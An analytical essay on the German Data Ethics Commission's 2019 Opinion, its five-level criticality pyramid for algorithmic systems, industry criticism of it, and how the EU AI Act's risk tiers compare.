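# The German Data Ethics Commission's criticality pyramid and the EU AI Act

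## The Data Ethics Commission and its 2019 Opinion

The Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission) was an expert body that the German Federal Government set up in July 2018 to advise it on the ethics and law of data, algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI). On 23 October 2019 it delivered its final report, the Opinion (Gutachten), with 75 recommendations. Among them is a scheme for sorting algorithmic systems into five levels by their potential for harm, with stricter rules at each higher level and a ban at the top. The Commission illustrated the scheme with a figure called the criticality pyramid and called for an EU regulation based on it. In 2024 the European Union adopted a law on AI, the AI Act, which also grades its rules by risk. This similarity raises the question of whether the German scheme influenced the Act.

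### Mandate and members

Germany's governing parties, the CDU, CSU and SPD, agreed to create the commission in their coalition agreement of early 2018. According to the English version of the Federal Ministry of the Interior and Community's *Data Ethics Commission* page, they promised that it would "within one year" give government and parliament a framework for data policy and for dealing with algorithms, AI and digital innovation. They hoped that answers to the ethical questions would speed up digitalisation and help to settle social conflicts over data. The Interior Ministry and the Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection took the lead, and in June 2018 they set out the government's key questions under three headings: algorithm-based forecasts and decisions, AI, and data. The government appointed 16 members on 18 July, and work began on 4 September. The members wrote their report independently,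 within the scope of the government's questions.

In *Alle meine Daten*, a speech from the month after the Opinion came out, Kelber (2019) estimated that the Commission's questions would have filled five to ten years. Ulrich Kelber had joined the Commission in January 2019, when he succeeded Andrea Voßhoff as Germany's Federal Commissioner for Data Protection. His seat was one of three that belonged to institutions. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) and the Federation of German Industries (BDI) held the other two, and all three could send different people as needed.

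Marit Hansen, a computer scientist and the data protection commissioner of the state of Schleswig-Holstein, was a member of the Data Ethics Commission. She described its work in *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020), an article in the journal FIfF-Kommunikation. The members came from law, medical ethics, philosophy, theology, economics, computer science and statistics, but lawyers outnumbered the other disciplines. Few members had thorough training in ethics. Hansen thought this mix suited the task, which was largely to propose options for regulation. In the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2019), a collection of academics' first reactions, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg regretted the legal emphasis. The researcher thought the Opinion gave too little weight to what computer scientists know about the variety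 of algorithms and the impossibility of predicting how people will use them.

Several members also held posts at European level. Co-chair Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of civil law in Vienna, was president of the European Law Institute. Her co-chair Christiane Woopen, a professor of medical ethics in Cologne, chaired the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. Paul Nemitz was an adviser in the European Commission's department for justice and consumers. An idea could have reached EU lawmakers through these posts, but the posts are not evidence that one did.

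The members met in private for at least two days every month and held a retreat of several days in July 2019 to debate drafts. They also held two public events, heard outside experts and exchanged views with parallel bodies such as the German parliament's inquiry commission on AI. No member received a fee. Hansen recalls that they agreed very quickly on abstract principles and found they needed discussion only when they came to the details, so they worked through concrete use cases. Kelber remembers some members arguing for freedom in medical research and others for protecting patients' data, and some supporting digital business and others defending employees.

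The commission's sixteen members adopted every recommendation by consensus. A professor of media law in Stuttgart told the Science Media Center that this could not be taken for granted, since a parliamentary inquiry commission on the internet had produced dissenting opinions in 2013. The consensus gave the Opinion more weight because the president of the industry federation and the head of the consumer federation both endorsed its call for an EU regulation. But the need for all members to agree may also have weakened some of the recommendations, which a lecturer in information systems at Münster found very cautious and vague.

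### What the Opinion covers

The Opinion runs to about 240 pages. It starts with general principles, including human dignity, self-determination, privacy and democracy, then covers technical explanations and the tools governments have for steering technology. The recommendations fall into two parts, which the Data Ethics Commission calls the data perspective and the algorithms perspective.

Recommendations 1 to 35 belong to the data perspective and cover where data come from and people's rights against those who use data about them or data they helped to generate. In these recommendations, the Data Ethics Commission rejected "data ownership", an exclusive right in data modelled on property, and proposed criminal penalties for re-identifying people in anonymised data.

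Recommendations 36 to 75 cover the algorithms perspective, meaning how a system works and how it affects individuals and society. The Data Ethics Commission separated this from the data perspective because a system can harm people even if it uses no personal data, as when a car with faulty braking software injures pedestrians. This part of the Opinion sets out the five levels and makes proposals on labelling, published risk assessments, supervision and liability. The proposals include a national centre of competence to provide technical expertise to the authorities that already supervise each sector. The Hamburg researcher warned that there were so many proposals that they might come to nothing unless politicians pursued them consistently.

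The government had asked about AI as a separate topic, but the Data Ethics Commission declined to treat it as one. It regarded AI as "merely one among many possible variants of an algorithmic system", sharing most of its ethical and legal problems with the rest. Kelber likewise said in his speech that the recommendations make no distinction by type of algorithm because ordinary, "classical" algorithms raise the ethical questions just as much. A simple points formula that wrongly refuses someone a flat harms them as much as a neural network that does so. The choice also means that the legislator does not have to define AI, a term whose meaning shifts with the technology.

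The word "system" also widens the object of regulation. The Data Ethics Commission wanted regulators to consider the software together with the training data, the people involved and the setting in which they use it. Hansen's article in FIfF-Kommunikation gives the example of a spam filter. Most people do not understand how their filter's algorithm works, yet they can reasonably use one if it moves suspect messages to a folder that they check from time to time. The folder and the habit of checking it make the filter safe to use, and an examiner who read only the code would miss both.

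This broad scope drew criticism from industry. In its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020), Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, complained that the Data Ethics Commission saw potential for harm even in the algorithm of a drinks vending machine. It warned that general regulation on this basis would lead to over-regulation and useless bureaucracy. The example is weaker than it sounds because the Commission itself used the vending machine to illustrate the lowest level, where no special rules apply, and Kelber held that the great majority of algorithms belong there. There is still the practical worry that, under a law covering all algorithmic systems, somebody has to establish that a given system is harmless.

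### Three kinds of decision

The Data Ethics Commission distinguished three degrees to which algorithms are involved in human decisions. A bank loan application can illustrate them.

In an **algorithm-based** decision, a human decides wholly or partly on the basis of information that an algorithm calculates. For example, a loan officer looks at an applicant's credit score, reads her payslips, asks about a gap in her employment and then decides.

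In an **algorithm-driven** decision, a human still decides, but the system's output shapes the decision so strongly that it restricts the human's real freedom to choose. Suppose the officer's screen shows a red light, he has four minutes for each case, and he must justify every departure from the system's proposal to his superior. He still signs the refusal himself, but he has little practical freedom to decide otherwise.

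An **algorithm-determined** decision takes effect without a human decision in the individual case. For example, an applicant fills in a form on a bank's website and receives a refusal a few seconds later.

Whether a decision is algorithm-based or algorithm-driven depends on working conditions, not on the software. Two branches of a bank could use an identical score and still fall into different categories, depending on how much time and discretion their staff have. That makes the distinction realistic, but hard for a supervisor to check from the outside.

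It matters legally because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have serious effects on a person. Article 22 therefore covers the refusal on the website, but a bank that puts an overworked officer in front of the red light can argue that a human decided. In recommendation 52, the Data Ethics Commission proposed first clarifying the scope of Article 22 and then adding protection for algorithm-based and algorithm-driven decisions, since the influence of such systems in practice "may be almost as significant" as that of fully automatic ones. In return, it was willing to replace the prohibition in Article 22 with a more flexible framework that adapts to the risk.

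In *Recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission* (2019), a two-page list of demands, the consumer federation vzbv asked European legislators to extend Article 22 to decisions that a machine prepares, arguing that human decision-makers often adopt these without further examination. The three terms were also used outside the debate on data protection. Öktem (2021) adopts them in *Algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme*, a paper for the German Institute for Human Rights, and observes that people struggle to contest both algorithm-driven and algorithm-determined decisions. Even those who learn that a decision has violated their rights can almost never see what the system based it on.

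### Ethics, law and the proposed EU regulation

By October 2019, Veronika Thiel had collected 109 ethical guidelines for AI for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, from 95 companies, universities, governments and other organisations. Reporting the count in the same issue of FIfF-Kommunikation as Hansen, she concluded that these organisations talked a great deal and put little into practice.

The Data Ethics Commission wrote that regulation "is necessary, and cannot be replaced by ethical principles". It gave two reasons. First, where fundamental rights are at stake, the democratically elected legislator should make the central decisions, and a company's code of conduct is no substitute for legislation. Second, binding rules give citizens and businesses grounds to trust that ethical principles will actually guide the digital transformation.

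The Data Ethics Commission acknowledged limits to this position. It held that not everything of ethical relevance should become law, and that overly rigid and detailed laws can slow German companies so much that they fall behind international competitors. It therefore wanted legislation to work alongside other instruments, including technical standards and self-regulation under state oversight. For example, it suggested a code based on the "comply or explain" model, which operators would have to declare their willingness to follow.

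Recommendation 43 names the form that the central piece of legislation should take: a new EU Regulation on Algorithmic Systems, or EU-ASR. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state. This one was to be horizontal, a single law for all sectors, with general rules on

- which algorithmic systems are admissible and how operators must design them,
- transparency and the rights of the people affected,
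- technical and organisational safeguards,
- supervisory institutions.

More specific laws for individual sectors, at EU or national level, would then fill in the detail. At both stages, legislators were to be guided by criticality, the Data Ethics Commission's measure of how likely a system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Kelber added the economic argument that developers would gain legal certainty and a level playing field, provided that the EU again applied its rules to everyone who sells on its market, wherever they are based.

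The Hamburg researcher also had doubts about the horizontal design. Rules that cover medicine, lending and social media at once are enormously complex to write, and the researcher told the Science Media Center that the EU-ASR might remain very abstract. The plan to add sectoral laws partly addresses this concern, but it leaves much of the difficult work to laws that the Data Ethics Commission did not draft.

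Recommendation 44 concerns the boundary between the EU-ASR and the GDPR. The Data Ethics Commission left the exact line to the drafting process but gave two reasons why the GDPR would not be enough on its own. Algorithmic systems can endanger people's property or bodily integrity, or discriminate against them, without processing any personal data, in which case the GDPR does not apply. The new regulation might also need to be more flexible than data protection law and more closely fitted to the degree of risk. The Commission did not settle which law should contain the new protection for the loan applicant facing the overworked officer. The vzbv noticed this gap and said legislators could close it either by amending Article 22 of the GDPR or by putting special provisions in the EU-ASR.

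### Expectations in October 2019

A German advisory body can recommend an EU regulation, but only the European Commission can formally propose one. The Data Ethics Commission therefore asked the Federal Government to work towards such a regulation in Brussels. Many observers thought the idea would reach the EU institutions.

*A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here's What the Future May Hold* (Meyer, 2019) appeared in the business magazine Fortune the day after the Opinion was published. It advised readers who wanted to know the future of AI regulation worldwide to look to Berlin. Meyer argued that German ideas about data tend to spread. German privacy rules had contributed to the GDPR, which was influencing policy around the world because of the EU's economic weight. The argument rests on one precedent, though Meyer could also point to the Data Ethics Commission's explicit request for EU-wide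 rules.

AlgorithmWatch expected the same for a more immediate reason. Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, wanted to propose AI rules by March 2020. AlgorithmWatch also mentioned that she was German, but that is weak evidence of what she would propose, and her timetable is the stronger argument. The organisation welcomed some of the recommendations but found others "blurry", and it doubted that thousands of existing systems would fit neatly into categories.

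Opponents also took the prospect seriously. Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that Meyer describes as a reliable defender of the technology industry, warned that EU legislation inspired by the German guidelines would be a "blueprint on what to do to fail in the digital economy". The Hamburg researcher took the opposite view and urged the government to use Germany's presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2020 to promote rules on data and algorithms.

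The Federal Government's first official response was modest. On 18 November 2019 it published the outline of a data strategy and promised that the strategy would take the recommendations into account, along with those of other expert reports (Bundesregierung, 2019). Hansen thought the European Commission might find some of the recommendations interesting, and hoped the English translation would open an international discussion. The full text was available in English by 3 March 2020, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Germany Opinion of the Data Ethics Commission* (2020). Von der Leyen's European Commission had published a white paper on AI in February 2020, and its draft regulation followed in April 2021.

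## How the five-level pyramid works

The Data Ethics Commission's scheme places an algorithmic system on one of five levels, based on an assessment of how critical the system is. The level determines which rules apply.

### Assessing criticality

Criticality combines the severity of the possible harm with its likelihood. The Data Ethics Commission named five factors that bear on severity:

- the importance of the rights and interests at stake, such as privacy, life and physical integrity, or protection from discrimination,
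- the harm that one individual could suffer, including non-material harm that is hard to express in money,
- the number of people affected,
- the total amount of harm,
- the harm to society as a whole, which may be far greater than the sum of the individual harms.

The last factor matters for systems that do little harm to any one person. For example, a news feed that shows each user slightly angrier posts may do little measurable damage to any of them but still make public debate worse.

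Likelihood depends partly on the properties of the system. The Data Ethics Commission listed the role of the algorithmic components in the decision, the complexity of the decision, its effects, and whether those effects can be reversed. The role of the algorithmic components connects the assessment with the three kinds of decision, since a human who really decides has a chance to catch an error before it does harm. Reversibility would fit just as well under severity, because a mistake is worse if nobody can undo it. The two lists are therefore better understood as a set of considerations than as two separate measurements.

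The severity and likelihood of harm may both depend on who operates the system. The Data Ethics Commission was stricter with the state than with private firms, and among firms it gave weight to market power. A customer turned down by one small lender can go to another, but this is little help if all lenders buy their scores from the same company. Recommendation 68 treats public authorities' use of algorithmic systems as "particularly sensitive" as a general rule and requires at least a comprehensive risk assessment, so in effect few state-run systems would count as harmless.

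The Data Ethics Commission attached no weights to these factors and set no thresholds between the levels. Recommendation 37 leaves both to the legislator, who should develop a single assessment scheme, with criteria, for all algorithmic systems. Without weights or thresholds, an assessor could apply the factors to software that ranks job applicants and still not know whether it belongs on Level 2, 3 or 4. The harm could be severe, because the software affects people's livelihoods and can discriminate against them. How likely the harm is depends on whether a recruiter ever looks at the applicants near the bottom of the list.

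An exact formula would have been hard to justify in any case. In *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, a white paper for the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel write that engineers can calculate the probability of a dangerous situation if they know how often each of its causes occurs. Ideally, this knowledge comes from experience with similar systems. With new AI systems, however, people often suspect or fear a harm without reliably knowing how often it will happen, especially when the harm is something like a violation of social norms or constitutional principles.

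### The five levels

Levels three and four each add measures to those the level below allows. Many of the measures are options for the legislator, which the Data Ethics Commission introduced with words such as "may".

**Level 1** is for applications with zero or negligible potential for harm. They need no special oversight and have to meet only the general quality requirements that apply to products with or without algorithms. The drinks vending machine belongs here. In the figure, specific regulation begins at the line above this level.

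**Level 2** covers applications with some potential for harm. Legislators can choose from after-the-fact checks, audits, duties to disclose information to supervisors, stronger transparency rules and rights to information for the people affected. Kelber said an authority would carry out an after-the-fact check when it had good reason to suspect a system was misbehaving. He also mentioned industry-specific codes of conduct, which supervisors would approve. These would include certified development processes and tests of the training data.

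The Opinion's example at this level is dynamic pricing without personalisation, in which an online shop changes its prices with supply and demand but doesn't tailor them to individual customers. According to the passage quoted in Bitkom (2020), the potential for harm is mostly low but still crosses the threshold of relevance, for instance because of hidden discrimination. A delivery service might charge more in districts where it has few competitors, and the people living there might mostly belong to a minority.

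Operators on Level 2 and above should also have to publish a risk assessment. Under Recommendation 49, it would cover the risks to self-determination, privacy, bodily and personal integrity, property and equal treatment, as well as the model's data and logic and measures of its quality and fairness. These measures could include error rates for particular groups, which could show whether a system wrongly rejects women more often than men. The assessment would also cover non-personal data.

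**Level 3** is for applications with "regular or significant" potential for harm, and adds ex-ante approval. Before using the system, an operator would need permission from an authority or would at least have to submit it to a preliminary check. The Data Ethics Commission wrote that such procedures "may be justified", and Kelber spoke of approval for specific cases, so not every application on this level would necessarily need approval. His example is personalised pricing, where the seller, unlike the shop on Level 2, uses what it knows about a particular customer to set that customer's price.

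**Level 4** is for applications with serious potential for harm. Supervisors might get a live interface to the system to monitor it continuously. Operators might also have to publish the factors in the calculation and their relative weights, the data and the decision-making model. If the operator is the state, the Data Ethics Commission wanted legislators to consider giving people an unconditional right to information. Kelber's example is the assessment of creditworthiness by companies with massive market power. A small lender using the same software might end up on a lower level, because market power is one of the factors that determine the level.

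**Level 5** is for applications with an untenable potential for harm, which the law should ban completely or partly. Kelber cited killings by autonomous weapons in which an algorithm determines the outcome. He distinguished these from software that only helps soldiers recognise objects.

Kelber attributed the examples of the vending machine and the shop with dynamic prices to the Opinion. He presented personalised prices and credit scoring as possible applications of Levels 3 and 4, and the weapons as an example of Level 5. His examples for the upper levels are good evidence of how one member understood the scheme, but they do not define the boundaries between levels.

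Some of the Opinion's other recommendations apply similar measures to particular fields without naming a level. Recommendation 69 would limit algorithmic systems in law-making and the courts to peripheral tasks, which amounts to a partial ban. Under recommendation 65, the government would examine a range of measures, up to licensing, for media intermediaries that act as gatekeepers to democracy.

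### Labelling and other duties

From Level 2 upwards, operators would have to make clear when and to what extent they use an algorithmic system. A second labelling duty would apply at every level when people may mistake a machine for a human and the confusion is ethically problematic. A chatbot that gives harmless advice about opening hours might need no other regulation, but its operator might still have to tell users that it is a machine. Kelber considered this duty especially urgent for social bots, automated accounts that can influence political opinion on social networks.

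Bitkom considered general labelling impractical and feared that it would make algorithms look inherently dangerous. It asked what customers gain from knowing that a machine handled their request if the request was granted in full. It suggested considering instead a right to manual review for people who receive an unfavourable automated decision. Such a right would help rejected loan applicants more than a label would, but they could use it only if they knew that the decision was automated, so some form of notice would still be necessary.

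The Data Ethics Commission also wanted companies and authorities that operate critical systems to appoint a contact person for supervisors, much as many companies already have a data protection officer. It wanted people to have access to information about algorithm-based decisions, to an extent that depended on criticality.

### Earlier graded schemes

The pyramid's direct predecessor was a 2019 proposal by the computer scientists Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig. It set out five classes of regulation for systems that make or prepare decisions by algorithm, whether or not the systems learn from data. According to Heesen and colleagues, the lowest class has no requirements, the classes above it carry increasing duties of inspection and transparency, and the highest is a ban. Heesen and colleagues state that the Data Ethics Commission built on this model, citing a specific page of the Opinion.

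Both schemes have five levels with the same end points, but they classify systems differently. Krafft and Zweig also started from the potential for harm to individuals and society. Their second dimension was the possibility of repairing the damage or having a wrong judgment reassessed. In their scheme, a system that wrongly rejects people is less of a problem if those people can easily get a second opinion. The Data Ethics Commission used the likelihood of harm as its second dimension and made reversibility one of several factors within it. It also widened the scope from decision-making systems to algorithmic systems in general.

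Canada also had a tool for grading automated systems, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Bitkom cited it as an example of other countries' approaches, which it thought drew finer distinctions than the five levels. The Canadian tool is a parallel to the pyramid, but that is not evidence that the Data Ethics Commission borrowed from it.

Grading requirements by risk is older than any of these proposals. Heesen and colleagues point to ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars. Under this standard, developers assign a system to one of four levels, A to D, and have to meet stricter requirements at the higher levels. A later law could therefore have taken the general idea of risk levels from many places, so we would need more specific evidence to connect it with the German scheme.

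### Bitkom's objections

Bitkom commented on the Opinion one recommendation at a time. It called the pyramid an interesting approach in principle and supported adapting rules to risk, but considered the five levels unworkable.

Bitkom's strongest objection is that the levels are hard to tell apart. It asked how anyone was supposed to distinguish "some" potential for harm from "regular or significant" and "serious" potential, and it found Levels 3 and 4 particularly hard to separate. The Opinion supports this criticism, since its descriptions of these two levels differ by little more than an adjective and the Data Ethics Commission considered approval procedures useful on both. Yet a company's duties could differ greatly between them, because on Level 4 it might have to publish its decision-making model. Bitkom wanted to know who would receive this information and how the law would protect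 trade secrets. Recommendation 48 provides for safeguards when journalists and researchers get access to information about a system, but recommendation 41, which deals with publication on Level 4, has no equivalent. Bitkom also criticized the lack of criteria for choosing between a complete and a partial ban on Level 5.

It is also unclear who would classify the systems. Bitkom asked whether operators would declare their own level or an authority would check it in advance. The duty to produce a risk assessment is circular, because it begins on Level 2, but an operator has to assess the risk to find out whether its system is on Level 2. The Data Ethics Commission could fairly reply that it had left the assessment scheme to the legislator. Hansen's article in FIfF-Kommunikation makes a similar point about the Opinion as a whole, which was never meant to contain draft laws or technical specifications.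 The pyramid as published was therefore a plan for a law, and supervisors could not yet use it as a test.

Bitkom objected to the vending machine partly because it served as the benchmark for a safe algorithm. It asked whether everything more dangerous would need supervision, and even claimed that washing machines would no longer count as free of risk, although Level 1 also includes applications with negligible potential for harm. Its complaint about the choice of examples is better founded. A wide range of ordinary software falls between a vending machine and an online shop with changing prices, and Bitkom was right to ask for more examples from that range. Hansen described her spam filter as less critical and systems that endanger life and limb as much more critical, but she did not assign either of them to a level.

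For a small company, the border between Levels 1 and 2 is the most important one. Drawing on experience with the impact assessments that the GDPR already requires, Bitkom argued that a serious risk assessment takes a lot of work, that the burden is heavier for start-ups than for large firms, and that repeating the assessment for well-tested procedures is pointless. The Opinion is not entirely consistent about whether Level 2 operators should have to publish one. Recommendation 40 lists a published risk assessment among several measures that legislators may choose for Level 2, while recommendation 49 describes it as a reasonable legal requirement for every operator from Level 2 upwards. Under recommendation 40, a legislator could exempt the online shop with dynamic prices, which would remove much of the burden that worried Bitkom.

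Another objection was that the Data Ethics Commission had not compared algorithms with the human decisions they replace. Bitkom wanted every assessment to include a reference scenario without an algorithm, with its own error rates and potential for harm. A system that learns from the records of a company that has discriminated for years may reproduce the existing discrimination, but it may also reveal it. The published criteria for criticality include no comparison with human decisions. The commission was familiar with the idea, though. Kelber reported its view that failing to use data can also be unethical, and recommendation 68 obliges the state to use the best available technologies.

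The omission matters more for some measures than for others. A hospital may reasonably want to inspect a diagnostic system closely even if it makes fewer mistakes than doctors, so the comparison with doctors is no argument against inspection or transparency. The comparison becomes important when an authority decides whether to approve the system or a legislator considers a ban, because rejecting or banning it would leave patients with the doctors' higher error rate.

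Bitkom further argued that a blanket classification in advance makes little sense because the use of algorithms changes. Developers write one for a certain purpose, extend it for another and later combine it with other software in a new setting. The two sides agree more than Bitkom acknowledged, since the Data Ethics Commission classified applications, not bare code, and wanted assessors to take later adjustments into account. The same algorithm could therefore be on Level 1 in one application and on Level 4 in another. Later changes still pose a problem, because an approval on Level 3 applies to the system as it was on the day of the check. Bitkom pointed out that authorities would either have to permit only "locked" algorithms, which no longer learn, or keep checking indefinitely. The live interface offers a way to keep checking, but the Data Ethics Commission proposed it only for Level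 4.

The Data Ethics Commission's test explicitly included both the potential for harm and the probability that harm would occur. Bitkom mistakenly wrote that the scheme appeared to consider only the abstract potential for harm. Other readers understood that it included both. The Weizenbaum Institute's *An AI test for Europe* (2021), for example, describes the model as a classical risk assessment based on severity and probability. Likelihood appears in the text that introduces the recommendations, but recommendations 36 to 42 and the labels in the figure refer only to potential for harm. Someone who worked through the recommendations in order, as Bitkom did, would therefore not come across the two-part test.

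Bitkom would have preferred a risk matrix that also distinguishes between fields of use. The researchers at the Weizenbaum Institute developed one. They doubted that a single scale could fit such varied systems, so they assessed the risks of the technology and of its application separately. In their example, a dating app may be impossible to understand from the outside and still be acceptable, because its users chose it freely and need not fear physical or financial harm. COMPAS, a program that American judges have used to estimate whether suspects will reoffend, scores badly on both dimensions. It uses 137 parameters, and researchers found that it overestimated the risk for people of colour. A simpler model with fewer parameters could reduce the technical risk and move the program from the red area of the matrix to the yellow one. A system's position on the pyramid doesn't show its operator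 what to improve in this way. But someone also has to decide where the borders between the matrix's coloured areas lie.

Bitkom suggested an alternative with three levels. The law would directly permit scenarios that are generally uncritical and prohibit those that are generally critical, preferably with a date for reviewing the ban. Everything in between would be a grey area, where companies could use a system if they took sufficient technical and organisational precautions. If a code of conduct for their industry covered the system, the law would treat it like an uncritical one.

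This model has two borders instead of the pyramid's four, and a company could look up the clear cases in the law. But it has no ex-ante approval or live supervision, so Kelber's dominant credit scorer could operate under a code its own industry had written. Bitkom acknowledged elsewhere in its statement that codes of conduct must not be paper tigers, especially when companies gain legal advantages by following them. The terms "generally critical" and "sufficient" would also need as much definition as the adjectives Bitkom objected to.

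## What the AI Act kept, changed and left out

### From the White Paper to the Act

The European Commission knew about the five levels before it proposed its own scheme. Its *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence*, published on 19 February 2020, mentions that the Data Ethics Commission had called for a "five-level risk-based system of regulation". The same paragraph lists a prototype data ethics seal in Denmark and a voluntary certification system in Malta. The European Commission used all three as evidence of "a real risk of fragmentation" in the internal market if the EU did nothing.

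This argument had a legal purpose, because Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU harmonise national rules if differences between them are likely to obstruct trade, as Gasparotti, Harta and Hoffmann noted in *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a brief for the Freiburg think tank cep. The German proposal therefore served as a sign that member states might adopt different rules, although the Data Ethics Commission had itself asked for a single EU regulation. The passage does not discuss the merits of five levels, and the White Paper's own scheme had two.

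Under that scheme, an AI application was high-risk only if it belonged to a listed sector, such as healthcare, and its use there was likely to involve significant risks. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, were exceptions and counted as high-risk in any sector. High-risk applications might have to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the legal requirements, before they went on sale. For all other AI, the European Commission considered only a voluntary quality label in addition to existing law.

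Several German respondents to the public consultation on the European Commission's AI White Paper wanted it to go further. The consumer federation vzbv (2020) called the White Paper's scheme "binary" and asked for graded levels that would apply in every sector, giving insurance, smart digital assistants and discrimination in e-commerce as examples. Christiane Wendehorst, who had co-chaired the Data Ethics Commission, also submitted a response with colleagues from a European Law Institute project, according to the University of Vienna's *Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020).

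In its reply, Germany's Federal Government asked for a classification with more than two levels. It doubted that existing EU law was enough for AI below the "high" risk level. It wanted the new scheme to grade risks by the size and likelihood of the damage, and to impose no specific controls on applications without potential for harm. This is close to the Opinion's definition of criticality and its rule for Level 1, but the reply never mentions the Data Ethics Commission, and risk assessments usually consider severity and likelihood. The government departed from the Opinion by asking for a definition of AI, one that would cover as many applications as possible.

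The government also asked the European Commission to reconsider the double test of sector and use, to examine bans on certain applications, and to set up a register of high-risk systems with a duty to report incidents. The draft regulation of April 2021 did all of this. Other respondents had made overlapping demands, so the match does not show whose reply was decisive.

The draft introduced the four tiers that people usually draw as a pyramid, and the final Act of 2024 kept them:

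- prohibited practices,
- high-risk AI systems, which are legal if they meet detailed requirements,
- systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots,
- all other AI, with minimal or no risk.

### The two schemes part by part

Three months after the draft came out, Wendehorst (2021) compared it with the Opinion in a talk in Trier, *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*. In the slides, Wendehorst acknowledges the similar pyramid and its "similar colours" but warns of "very important differences" underneath. The final Act removed some of these differences and kept others.

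| Part | Data Ethics Commission, 2019 | AI Act, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Algorithmic systems of every kind | AI systems, with separate rules for general-purpose AI models |
| Sorting method | Criteria applied to each application | Fixed lists of product laws and uses |
| Who has duties | Mainly operators | Mainly providers, with fewer duties for deployers |
| Entry control | Approval or preliminary check by an authority, from Level 3 | Conformity assessment, often by the provider itself |
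| Live supervisory access | Possible on Level 4 | None, but authorities can inspect documents and data |
| Published risk assessment | From Level 2 | No general duty; many public bodies publish a summary |
| Labelling | From Level 2, and at every level where people may mistake a machine for a human | Chatbots, synthetic content and some other uses |
| Explanations for those affected | Depending on criticality | On request, for decisions based on most of the listed high-risk uses |
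| Bans | Any application with untenable potential for harm | Ten listed practices |

The 2021 draft of the AI Act included statistical methods in its definition of AI, which Wendehorst called "extremely broad and flexible". The final definition is narrower. It requires a system to infer from its input how to produce an output, and the Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. A simple points formula that wrongly refuses someone a flat would therefore probably fall outside the Act, though the German scheme would cover it.

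The Act sorts AI systems differently from the Data Ethics Commission, and most of the other differences follow from this. The Data Ethics Commission wanted someone to assess every application against a set of criteria. Under the Act, the legislator has done most of that assessment in advance, and a company looks up its system in a list. Article 6 puts two kinds of AI in the high-risk class. The first is AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, if those laws require an outside check. The second is AI for the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

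The lists largely settle Bitkom's question of who classifies a system, and they remove the circularity in the Opinion's duty to assess risk. But the high-risk rules do not cover a harmful use that the legislator did not think of or did not want to include.

Something like criticality survives in Article 7, which allows the European Commission to add, change or remove uses in Annex III. The European Commission's *Bericht gemäß Artikel 112 Absatz 1 der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the lists, explains that a new use must belong to one of the eight areas and carry a risk at least as great as the uses already listed, considering both the severity and likelihood of harm. Article 7's criteria include the number of people at risk, a human's ability to override the system, and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. The Opinion has counterparts to all of these. Article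 7 also counts a system's benefits, which the Opinion's published criteria omit. But the European Commission applies the criteria to whole categories of use, and no company has to apply them to its own system.

Under Article 6(3), a provider can declare that a listed system is not high-risk if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence decisions. The provider must document its reasons and register the system. This exemption resembles the Data Ethics Commission's distinction between degrees of machine involvement, but it never applies to profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Credit scoring is profiling, so the system is high-risk whether the loan officer studies the applicant's payslips (an algorithm-based decision) or obeys the red light (an algorithm-driven one).

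The AI Act follows EU product law and places most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design for human oversight. They then carry out a conformity assessment. Recital 43 of the 2026 amendments (Council of the EU, 2026) confirms that outside assessment bodies are involved under Annex III only for biometric systems, a limit Wendehorst had questioned in 2021. These bodies are certified testing organisations and need not be public authorities, so their assessment is not the ex-ante approval that the Data Ethics Commission had in mind. The Act comes closest to such approval for live facial recognition by police in public places, where each use needs permission from a court or independent authority.

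A provider completes its assessment before the system reaches a bank, so it cannot know how much time loan officers there will have for each case. Article 27 partly fills this gap by requiring certain deployers (organisations that use AI professionally) to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. These deployers are public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance. They must report the results to the supervisory authority. Public authorities, except police and migration authorities, must also put a summary in an EU database. Banks do not have to publish anything.

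Under the AI Act, supervisors can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data, through a remote connection if appropriate, to examine how the provider built the system. The live interface that the Data Ethics Commission proposed for Level 4 would also have let them watch the system in operation. The Act leaves continuous monitoring to providers, who must report serious incidents.

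The Act comes closest to the Opinion on labelling. Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. This duty also covers high-risk chatbots, although the usual diagram of the Act shows transparency as a separate tier. The Data Ethics Commission similarly wanted the duty to apply at every level. The Act adds a duty to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable way. It does not require a general label for algorithmic decisions, but deployers must inform people when an Annex III system makes or supports decisions about them.

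The 2021 draft of the Act required providers to explain their systems only to the business using them. Wendehorst criticised the absence of explanations and individual rights for the people affected. Article 86 of the final Act covers most kinds of Annex III system. A person seriously affected by a decision that relies on one is entitled to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made it. If a loan officer rejects an applicant because a system advised it, the applicant can therefore ask why, which Article 22 of the GDPR did not clearly allow. The Act gives no right to a new decision by a human.

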